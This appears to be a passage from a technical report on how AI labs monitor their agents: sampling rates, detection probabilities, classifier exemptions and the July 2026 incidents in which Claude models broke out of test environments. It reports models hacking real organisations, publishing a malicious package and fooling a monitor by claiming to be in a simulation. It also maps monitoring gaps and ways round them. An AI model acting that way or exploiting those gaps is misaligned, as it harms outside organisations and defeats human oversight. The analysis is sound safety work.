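Reading the history raised recall on split requests from 78% to well over 90%, so the cheaper check that skips the history misses several times as many of these attacks. The history helped against injections only when the monitor judged the agent's actions. When the monitor judged the requests, its false-positive rate never fell below 63%, because every injection trace in the test contains the malicious instruction, whether or not the agent obeys it. The text alone therefore does not separate harmful traces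 from harmless ones.

Timing was good on injections, where the harm usually follows within a couple of messages, and poor on split requests. Even the 50% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best threshold for each timing figure on the same traces they used for the test. Fixing the threshold beforehand lowered the timing scores on split requests by about 12 percentage points on average.

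On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28–48% of the traces in which the agent refused the first harmful step. A company reviewing its own agents would spend time reading those traces even though nothing had gone wrong.

All these figures probably overstate what a monitor would catch in real use. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tools, and no attacker in the main test tried to evade the monitor.

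A smaller monitoring model would save money but detect injections less reliably. A model with 27 billion parameters scored a harmful injection trace above a harmless one about 98% of the time, compared with 81% for a model with 2 billion. A company can still save money with a strong monitor that sees the full history by running it less often.

### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's internal monitoring in August 2026 used two monitors and five rates. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, lists them in a table that matches the passages thezvi quotes. In this table, a scaffold is the software that runs a model as an agent. The output is what the model writes at one step, and the input is everything it reads first, which for an agent usually includes the history of the run.

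| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with written reasoning, from the most common agent scaffolds | Output only | All |
| Other steps with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Steps from common coding scaffolds where a tool call might have a real impact | Input and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
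| All traffic | Input and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The monitor that reads inputs also checks everything the output-only monitor flags, so part of the system is a cascade.

Cost and danger explain most of the differences between the rates. A monitor that reads only outputs doesn't have to reread the history at each step, so it is affordable to run on every step from the common scaffolds. The monitor that also reads inputs does have to reread the history, which costs more, so Anthropic uses it most on steps where an agent could do damage. Steps without a tool call are checked least, on the theory that an agent that takes no action can do no harm. thezvi objects that an agent could plan or try to persuade its user in those steps, and that a monitoring system should never give agents a completely safe zone.

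The 25% rate covers more than 25% of a long run, because the monitor also reads the history of each step it samples. If a run has ten impactful steps and each has a 25% chance of being sampled, the chance that the monitor samples at least one is 94%. This may partly explain why, according to rud.is, about half of all text from agent scaffolds at some point reaches the monitor that reads inputs.

Some traffic is not counted in any of the five rates. The system covers most but not all internal users, and it leaves out some uses other than coding, though Anthropic logs most of that traffic. In one incident, an employee's agents deleted many computing jobs. The employee's use was not logged, and the company learned of the incident from the deletion.

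Anthropic also admits that a model that knows enough about its situation could predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. It withheld the details from the public version. According to rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. All were less severe than the ones Anthropic already knew about. When asked to guess the most important weaknesses, Anthropic's models did not mention the ones Anthropic already knew about, which is mild evidence that the models could not yet exploit them deliberately.

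Thezvi recommends giving every output, whatever its type, a small random chance of being checked, which would close the predictable gaps. The 0.02% rate comes close to this, but Anthropic describes it as inconsistent, and checking one case in 5,000 would rarely catch anything that happens only a few times.

### OpenAI's near-complete coverage

OpenAI said in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time and read the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. More serious cases went to people within 30 minutes. Most of the unmonitored 0.1% came from bespoke or local setups rather than being spread randomly, so an agent in one of those setups might never be checked.

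IT Brief Australia reports that the system monitored tens of millions of coding traces in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own tests, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. That is at most about one alert in 20,000 traces. If OpenAI had read a random 0.2% of the traces, it would have seen about two of those 1,000 conversations.

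The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is a weak test of recall, because employees mostly report what is easy to notice. A harder problem is that the same model can be both agent and monitor, so if it set out to deceive its developers, it might also fail to report itself. OpenAI's staff have replied that older models also check the traces, and that the misbehaviour they see comes from an excessive drive to finish the task, not from a hidden plan.

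OpenAI and Anthropic differ less in their monitoring than their figures of 99.9% and 0.2% suggest. OpenAI's figure is for coding agents, and Anthropic's output-only monitor also checked every step that contained written reasoning in Anthropic's own common scaffolds. The clearer difference is that OpenAI's monitor read the full context nearly every time, while Anthropic's did so for a quarter of the impactful coding steps. OpenAI has since added the longer chain of checks that begins with activation probes.

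### The chance of catching at least one

A monitor that samples will miss most individual cases at a low rate, but a company may need only one catch to learn that something is wrong. Suppose agents produce n harmful traces. The company samples each trace with probability p, and the monitor flags a harmful trace it reads with probability r, its recall. A given trace then leads to a flag with probability p × r and escapes with probability 1 − p × r. If the traces are independent, all n escape with probability (1 − p × r)ⁿ, so

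chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p × r)ⁿ

With a recall of 0.9, the number of harmful traces needed for a given chance is as follows.

| Sampling rate | Traces for a 50% chance | Traces for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2 |
| 25% | 3 | 12 |
| 5% | 16 | 66 |
| 0.2% | 385 | 1,663 |
| 0.02% | 3,851 | 16,642 |

When p × r is small, the 50% column is roughly 0.7 ÷ (p × r) and the 95% column is roughly 3 ÷ (p × r). At low sampling rates, a better monitor reduces these numbers only slightly. Even with perfect recall, a 0.2% sample would need 347 harmful traces for an even chance of catching at least one. Doubling the rate to 0.4% with recall unchanged would cut that number to 193.

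In the formula, r must be the recall of the whole system, including the filter. If the second stage discards half of the true alarms, r falls to 0.45, and a 0.2% sample needs 770 traces for an even chance of detection.

The formula also works when a company samples single steps instead of whole traces, as Anthropic does with its coding agents. In that case, n is the total number of harmful steps. The monitor has more chances to catch a long attack than a short one, and only one chance to catch an attack that consists of a single command.

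### When traces are not independent

The formula assumes that the monitor has an independent chance of flagging each harmful trace. That assumption fails when the monitor misses a whole kind of behaviour. Suppose ten kinds of misconduct are equally common, and a monitor has 90% recall because it always recognises nine of them and never recognises the tenth. If an agent repeats the tenth kind 10,000 times, the monitor will miss it every time, even if it reads every trace. If an agent repeats one kind and nobody knows in advance which, the chance of catching it is at most 90%, although the formula would put it near 100%.

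If the harmful traces share an uncertain flag probability q, the true chance of catching at least one is never higher than the formula gives for the average q, because (1 − q)ⁿ is a convex function of q. A company that uses an average recall in the formula will therefore tend to be overconfident.

Sampling can also miss all the harmful traces if they come from a scaffold that the monitoring does not cover. An agent that can tell which traffic gets little coverage could move its misconduct there, which is one risk of publishing the sampling rates.

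The formula understates what a company can learn after the first harmful trace is found, because people then know what to look for and can search old records for similar ones. In July 2026, another company made the first discovery.

### The July 2026 incidents as a test

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations on July 23 and stopped running new ones. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by July 24 it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

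All three incidents began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the evaluation partner, had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

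The earliest of these incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. In the same month, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) had acknowledged errors in the company's monitoring and said it hoped to improve its coverage. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the incidents either. In a letter to the company from the US Congress, Rep. Casar's office objected that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. The timing supports this objection, since the review started two days after OpenAI's announcement.

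Anthropic has since written that it monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. It does not give the sampling rate. rud.is places the incidents behind the higher risk rating in the 0.2% tier, but Anthropic's posts of July 30 and August 31 do not confirm this.

Suppose, for illustration, that the sampling rate had been 0.2%. The chance that a sample would include at least one of three runs is 1 − 0.998³, or about 0.6%. The three incidents actually involved six runs, which raises the chance to about 1.2%. For an even chance of including at least one of the six, Anthropic would have had to sample about 11% of the runs, or some 15,400. These figures assume that the monitor detects every incident in the sampled runs.

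The full review found in about a day what the sample had missed for months. It was fast partly because it had a narrower target than a general monitor, looking only for evidence that Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. But in a later account, Anthropic explains that the AI agent it had left to do the search overlooked a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems, and which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The much wider scan of 481 million transcripts then found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

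### Whether the monitor would have recognised them

Anthropic also ran its offline monitor on the first three incidents. This tests the monitor's recall separately from the effect of sampling. The monitor flagged about half of the actions in Opus 4.7's attack. It would also have flagged the research model's run, though probably only because the model noticed and wrote down the harm it had done.

The monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, where it flagged only about 1% of actions. It treated the attack as permitted because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic removed this written reasoning, leaving only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions.

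This is a real example of errors that are not independent across steps. The same mistaken reasoning ran through the whole trace, so reading more steps would have given the monitor the same false evidence of safety each time. An agent's reasoning can help a monitor identify the agent's intentions, but it can also mislead the monitor, as it did here. A second monitor that sees only the actions would make different mistakes, much as a probe and a text classifier do.

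Because the runs were long, sampling single actions would have been far more likely to reveal this incident than sampling whole transcripts at the same rate. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic examined most closely, the attack on the real company lasted about 150 actions. If Anthropic had sampled 0.2% of actions and the monitor had flagged half of those it read, the chance of at least one flag would have been about 14%. If the other three runs were similar, the chance over all four would have been about 45%. These estimates assume that the flags are independent.

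Checks designed to block actions did better than the offline monitor on the Mythos 5 run. Claude Code's automatic approval classifier would have blocked 66% of the actions in that run and 55% in the Opus 4.7 run. It would have blocked only 7% in the research model's run, which looked more like the ordinary exercises that the classifier's instructions allow. The cyber classifiers on Anthropic's public models would have stopped all three runs almost immediately, mainly because the prompts described an attack. Anthropic switches these classifiers off for cybersecurity tests for the same reason.

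### The UK AI Security Institute's runs

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own tests, in which it had deliberately given models internet access and removed their usual safeguards. According to rud.is, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models between July 25 and 28, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious one, the agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

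The behaviour was common here, appearing in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%. If a reviewer could catch 90% of the runs that showed it, reading about nine runs at random would have given them about an even chance of catching at least one. Anthropic's three incidents involved only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of about nine of those runs would almost certainly have included none of the six.

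### What a sample can and cannot do

Random sampling works well for measuring behaviour that happens often. If 1% of traces show some fault, a random sample of 10,000 will put the rate between about 0.8% and 1.2%, and that range is almost the same whether the company has a million traces or a billion. Reading all of them would cost far more and improve the estimate only slightly.

Anthropic's investigation tracked how often models in training argued their way around a constraint. For Mythos 5, the rate was 3.4% of training episodes early in training, 1.7% midway and 2.0% late. A random sample of 5,000 episodes at each stage would have a margin of error of half a percentage point or less, which is small enough to detect the fall from 3.4% to 1.7% but not the rise to 2.0%.

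The same company found that about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes contained reasoning that reckless or dishonest behaviour was acceptable because the setting was simulated. A random sample of 100,000 episodes would contain about 25 of these, but a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none, and the company might conclude that such reasoning never occurred.

Sampling is much weaker against a rare act that cannot be undone. The chance of catching a single harmful trace is the sampling rate times the monitor's recall (p × r), or 0.18% at a 0.2% rate and 0.9 recall. Detection may also come too late. PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, and by then 15 systems had run it. An offline monitor that read every trace the next morning would not have protected them.

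The case for sampling therefore depends partly on how many attempts a dangerous plan takes. In its risk report, Anthropic argues that a model could hardly succeed at serious sabotage even once without thinking about it many times, and that monitoring would catch at least one of those times. The formula supports this where coverage is high. At a 25% sampling rate, a dozen such traces give a 95% chance of catching at least one, but at 0.2% the same chance requires more than 1,600. thezvi doubts the argument because the warning signs might look like the minor misbehaviour that companies already see and tolerate. In that case the monitor would read the trace, and perhaps flag it, without anyone recognising the danger.

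### What Anthropic changed after the incidents

Anthropic's main response was to add checks that run before an action takes effect. Its post of August 31 describes a classifier that monitors evaluations in real time for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. In later tests on the incidents, Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors caught these behaviours reliably. That is encouraging, though Anthropic built the monitors with these incidents in mind.

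A similar classifier now runs in the higher-risk environments that Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completed tasks. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor stops it might learn to evade the monitor, and Anthropic says it modified this version to avoid creating that incentive. Anthropic had paused the higher-risk environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August, awaiting human review or an updated classifier.

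Anthropic published no new sampling rates when it extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, so the August figures may be out of date. An unknown share of those uses also remains outside the monitoring. In its later investigation, Anthropic said it was running another offline classifier on internal traffic, with instructions aimed at incidents like these, and was working to make its monitors less easily influenced by an agent's reasoning.

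Automated monitors also reviewed transcripts from recent internal evaluations. They found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox (its isolated test environment) to reach outside systems. They did find that models had used several misconfigurations, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere.

The largest gap was in outside testing, since the July incidents happened in a partner's environment. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and to end any run that goes beyond the agreed scope. It is also building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than these.

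## Actions, users and inputs exempted by a fixed rule

A fixed exemption means a whole class of cases is never checked, whereas random sampling gives every case some chance of a check, even if it is only one in 5,000. Someone lists the actions, accounts, systems or parts of an input to exempt, and the software compares each case with that list before running the check.

Comparing a case against a fixed list takes almost no computing, and no other selection rule needs less. The outcome is also fully predictable. Developers like knowing which steps will run without a pause, and an auditor can read the list and dispute what is on it. But an attacker who learns the list can also plan around it.

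Under a fixed exemption, unlike under random sampling, repeated attacks don't make detection more likely. If an agent produces 1,000 harmful traces and a perfect monitor reads a random 0.2% of all traces, the monitor has about an 86% chance of catching at least one. If the harmful traces all belong to an exempt class, the chance is zero, however many there are.

Exempting a class of cases by a fixed rule is safe only if the cases in it can do no harm or another check stops the harm later. This has to stay true as the software and its users change, and the list of exemptions will look the same when it no longer is.

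### Actions that skip Claude Code's classifier

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Its exemptions are unusually well documented. Anthropic divides the actions into three groups, two of which skip the classifier, and most actions fall into those two.

- Tools that cannot change anything run freely. They include reading files, searching text, moving around the code and updating the agent's own to-do list. Rules that the user has written to allow particular commands also take effect at this point.
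- Writing and editing files inside the project's own folder needs no check either.
- Everything else goes to the classifier: shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, outside tools, file operations elsewhere on the machine, and the launching of further agents, known as subagents.

Reading a file can lead to harm even though it doesn't delete or send anything. The file may contain text that someone planted to hijack the agent, or a password that the agent could later leak. To catch planted text, Anthropic uses a separate probe that scans whatever a tool returns and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent. Leaking the password would take a further action, such as a web request, which the classifier checks. Exempting file reads is therefore reasonable only while both checks work.

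Anthropic gives two reasons for exempting edits inside the project. Ordinary coding consists largely of such edits, so checking each one would slow everything down, and users can review them through version control (software that records every change to a project). The second reason holds only if users do review the edits, and users who approve 97% of permission prompts may not read every changed line either.

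An edit can also contain a program. The agent can write a harmful script without a check, but running the script takes a shell command, which goes to the classifier. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what the script would do, however innocent the command that starts it looks. Auto mode only partly covers code that the agent writes and somebody else runs. When the agent uploads its changes to a shared repository, the classifier should block a change that would send secrets out once an automated build runs it, according to Anthropic's documentation. The classifier doesn't protect a user who runs the new code by hand.

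All the past misbehaviour that Anthropic describes when explaining the design would have reached the classifier. In one case, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In another, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching for other access keys, which might have belonged to a different task. These cases support the exemptions, but only for kinds of mistake that Anthropic already knew about.

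### Exemptions that users write themselves

The user's own allow rules are harder to defend. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that let some shell command run without a prompt. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule that allows one in practice allows anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

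These rules made sense to people who were tired of clicking "approve", but in auto mode they would have exempted exactly the commands that can do the most damage. Claude Code therefore suspends the broad rules in auto mode and restores them when the user leaves it. This requires a list of rules that count as too broad, and Anthropic concedes that any such list will be incomplete.

Narrow rules stay in force, such as one that lets the agent run a project's tests. Such a rule usually matches the start of a command. If the rest of the command contains something destructive that the rule's author did not foresee, the command runs without reaching the classifier. Anthropic documents this weakness and offers an optional setting that suspends every shell rule, so that nearly all shell commands go to the classifier. With the setting on, commands that used to run instantly have to wait for the classifier.

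Rules that add a check have the same weakness as rules that remove one. A user can require human approval whenever the agent uploads code, but the rule doesn't match if the agent writes the upload command in a different form. Anthropic suggests a small program that inspects the full text of each command as a firmer limit.

Claude Code's classifier ignores exemptions stored in the project's own folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise include its own. An individual developer at a company can write exceptions that override some of the company's block rules. To set a limit that no exception can override, the company has to use a hard block.

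### What the two stages do with the remaining actions

The fast filter checks every action that is not exempt, and the slower stage, which reasons in writing, checks those the filter flags. The filter has instructions to block when in doubt. Both stages read the same material, and their prompts differ only in the last instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

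By rule, both stages read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose and everything that the tools returned, mainly for security, though this also reduces the amount of text to check. An agent can write a persuasive excuse for a bad action, as happened when Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled Anthropic's offline monitor, and hostile instructions usually enter through tool results.

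The classifier performed worse on Anthropic's test of agents that overstep when Anthropic put the prose and the tool results back into its input. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The version Anthropic chose has a known gap. If the agent acts on job number 123, for example, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

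Anthropic tested the two stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to smuggle data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

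The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but makes misses between two and a half and just over three times as common. The 17% miss rate on the real cases is about nine actions out of 52. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to about 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, if a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, the classifier might treat the request as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

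The second stage lets more dangerous actions through, but it also blocks fewer harmless ones, so it interrupts long sessions less often. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. With only the first stage, the false-positive rate is 8.5%, and harmless actions alone would trigger 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions on average. With both stages, the rate is 0.4%, and this would take about 5,000 actions. Without the second stage, long sessions would therefore keep falling back on human approval, and the paid testers in Anthropic's study caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

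Anthropic says 17% is a clear improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step back for people who review every action carefully. It still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

These error rates do not include the effect of the exemptions. If one in ten dangerous actions were exempt from the check, the share caught would fall from 83% to about 75%, but the classifier's test results would not change.

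### Auto mode as the default

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual paid plans and its Team plans. A week earlier, Anthropic had stopped charging those users for the extra tokens the classifier uses, which removed one reason to leave auto mode off. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to select the mode themselves. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

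The change matters most for sessions that previously had no check. About 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission prompts. But people who had chosen a different default kept it, or at most received a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. The new default may therefore have the least effect on the users with the widest exemptions.

Anthropic also gave the classifier more information before the launch. The classifier now checks whether an upload's destination is public or private, and it receives a record of unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard that work. Under a new rule, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, whatever the user has written.

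Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the improved classifier with synthetic attacks that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks in the project, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything Claude does unprompted, so the 7% does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use or replace the 17% from the 52 real cases.

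Weaker evidence from real sessions also favours auto mode. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves and may well have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would produce a gap like this even if both modes were equally safe.

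A further test by the company Trajectory Labs provides little evidence about the classifier. The company ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Even with no permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average.

Claude Code limits the damage from accidental exemptions by blocking an action if the classifier fails to return a usable verdict. A fault in the check therefore causes an interruption that the user notices. Engineers call this failing closed, as opposed to failing open, where a fault lets everything through.

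### Contractors who inherited an internal exemption

In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models guarded by classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that from then until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where people rate Claude's answers and talk to it to produce training data.

Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate fixed answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of the vendors had no screening that would have stopped even a fairly unsophisticated would-be weapons maker. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

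The cause was a configuration flag, not a decision to save money. Anthropic had meant the flag only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so anything the classifiers would have flagged "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Afterwards, the only way to find such an exchange was to go back to the raw transcripts.

The case nevertheless shows how exemptions, including those a company adopts to save money, can remain after the reasons for them no longer hold. An exemption for internal use presumably depends on the company having hired the users, knowing roughly what they are working on and being able to ask them about it. Little of that was true of 50,000 people recruited by outside firms, but the software checked only the flag.

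No one had a reason to complain about the exemption. Users protest when a check raises too many false alarms, and engineers look into it, but when a check is missing, users get their answers, reviewers have less to read and the system runs slightly faster. If the exemption had expired every few months unless someone renewed it, people would have had to ask who was using it.

Separate switches for blocking and logging would probably have exposed the gap much sooner. In a later review, Anthropic found 1,197 transcripts from the period that a model judged high risk, or between three and four a day. If the classifiers had kept recording even a fraction of these while blocking none, reviewers would have regularly seen flagged exchanges that had not been blocked. Tests that confirm a check is running would also have exposed the gap sooner.

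For that review, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people sent on the platforms in those eleven months and flag harmful biological content. Of the 1,197 flagged transcripts, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

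This is reassuring, but the review also had a fixed exemption. People read every flagged transcript from outside the known tests, but only a small sample from inside them. Yet Anthropic itself considered a red-teaming job plausible cover for an attacker, because dangerous questions from a red-teamer look like assigned work. If the 30 transcripts in the sample were drawn at random from the 378 flagged ones, about 35 of the 378 could have been real misuse and there would still have been about a 1 in 20 chance that the sample contained none of them. The review would also have missed any misuse that Sonnet 5 passed as harmless, because nobody read those transcripts.

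Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk of an attack. Most of the conversations were short, and the company believes that serious help with a biological weapon takes sustained interaction over weeks. thezvi doubts this assumption in general, because someone stuck on one problem might get past it in a single conversation. The review found no sign that anyone had tried, which is compatible with both views.

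Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. After discovering the gap, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks this is the right concern, and adds that people who claim to have got around a company's classifiers may simply have found a route on which the classifiers do not run.

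In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed a second such route on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them direct access to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks the key also worked for Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, with no blocking biological classifiers in place. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of it. The contractors did not get customer data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

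### Evaluations exempted because they were supposed to be sealed

The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations also involved an exemption whose condition no longer held. Running those tests without the public models' cyber safeguards is sensible as long as the model cannot reach real systems, but the exemption stayed in place after the misconfiguration gave the model internet access.

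Anthropic's first search for such incidents also relied on a belief about which runs mattered. It covered only runs in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet, and it missed the fourth incident. The wider search that followed included many evaluations unrelated to hacking, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It checked the transcripts themselves for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, so it did not rely on what people believed about each environment.

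### An employee outside the logs

Exemptions can also apply to a person's account. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored an employee's use of AI, and that employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. According to rud.is, old instructions that nobody had revisited caused the agent to launch subagents with their permission checks switched off. The monitoring did not cover the subagents either, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs.

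With no monitoring to warn it, Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record. With a record, the company could have looked for signs of intent in the agent's reasoning.

Three exemptions had to coincide: the unlogged account, the unmonitored subagents and the disabled permission checks. They were linked, because an exempt agent created the subagents and the instructions that launched them also removed their permission checks. In this way, an exemption for one account can spread to every agent that the account's first agent creates. The link made the exemptions more likely to coincide than three independent ones, which would all apply in about one run in 8,000 if each applied to 5% of runs.

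Auto mode handles subagents differently because their orders come from another agent rather than the user. These orders appear where a user's message normally would, so a classifier that reads only the subagent's record would treat any order as authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task when the first agent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's request. The classifier reviews the subagent's actions again before the results go back, in case something the subagent read had hijacked it. If the classifier finds a problem at this stage, it only adds a warning, because the actions have already happened.

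Auto mode has also stopped a similar accident inside Anthropic. In a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic reports that the classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

After the deletion, Anthropic introduced blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the subagents from running without permission checks. It has only partly closed the gap in monitoring. In August 2026, it wrote that its offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive clusters, and that it was working on this.

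### Inputs too long to inspect in full

Many checks run on every input but read only up to a fixed size limit, so the rest of a long message or file is exempt.

Web application firewalls are a common example. They search requests for signs of attack, such as database commands hidden in a form, before the requests reach a website. The firewall has to hold each request in memory during inspection while the visitor waits, so a few very large requests could slow the site for everyone. Vendors therefore limit how much of a request's body the firewall reads.

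AWS WAF, Amazon's firewall, makes customers decide how a rule handles requests above the cap. The rule can inspect the part that fits and ignore the rest. It can also treat every oversized request as a match, which for a blocking rule means rejecting it, or as a non-match, which exempts the whole request from that rule. For some Amazon services, customers can also pay for a higher cap.

The best choice depends on what the site normally receives. Legitimate requests to a login page are short, so rejecting long ones harms almost nobody. A site where people upload photographs or contracts would turn away its own customers if it rejected long requests. It could reject them everywhere except on the upload page and check uploaded files with a different tool, but someone would then have to remember that the upload page is exempt.

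Virus scanners also need limits to avoid exhausting the resources of the machine they run on. A small compressed archive can unpack into an enormous amount of data, and archives can contain further archives. ClamAV, a widely used open-source scanner, limits the size of each file, the total amount of data it unpacks and the number of nested layers it opens.

By default, ClamAV does not raise an alert when a file exceeds a limit, so someone who sees only that a scan found no threats cannot tell which files passed and which the scanner skipped. An administrator can turn on alerts for files that exceed a limit, but these will also flag large, harmless files.

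Classifiers that screen text for a language model have the same problem, since small models save compute partly by processing little text at a time. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier for detecting prompt injection and similar attacks, has a window of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. The models it protects can process documents hundreds of times as long. Checking only the first window would cover about 1% of a 50,000-token document.

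Meta recommends cutting longer inputs into pieces and checking the pieces in parallel. This restores full coverage and keeps the delay short, but the computing cost rises in proportion to the length of the document. False alarms rise too, because the classifier gets a new chance to be wrong with each piece. If it wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability f, and its errors on k pieces are independent, then

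chance of a false alarm on the whole document = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

A document of 50,000 tokens splits into 98 pieces. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per piece, the classifier would wrongly flag about 9% of harmless documents of that length. With a rate of 1% per piece, it would wrongly flag about 63%. To keep the rate for whole documents at 0.1%, the operator would need a rate of about 0.001% per piece. That requires a much stricter threshold, which makes the classifier miss more attacks.

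Cutting an input into pieces can also split a malicious instruction so that neither part looks suspicious by itself. Overlapping the pieces by half prevents this for short instructions but roughly doubles the number of pieces, and so the cost. If the parts of an attack are far apart, overlapping does not help, and the classifier needs a window long enough to hold them all. That makes each check more expensive, which the length limit was meant to avoid.

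## Stack-overflow protection added only to functions that look risky

A compiler can automatically exempt parts of a program from a safety check, using a rule that estimates from the source code which parts are risky. The best-known example is the stack canary, a check for stack overflows that can be added only to risky-looking functions, the small blocks of instructions that make up a program. The compiler applies the rule when it builds the program, so every copy has the same exempt functions until someone builds it again.

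### What a canary detects

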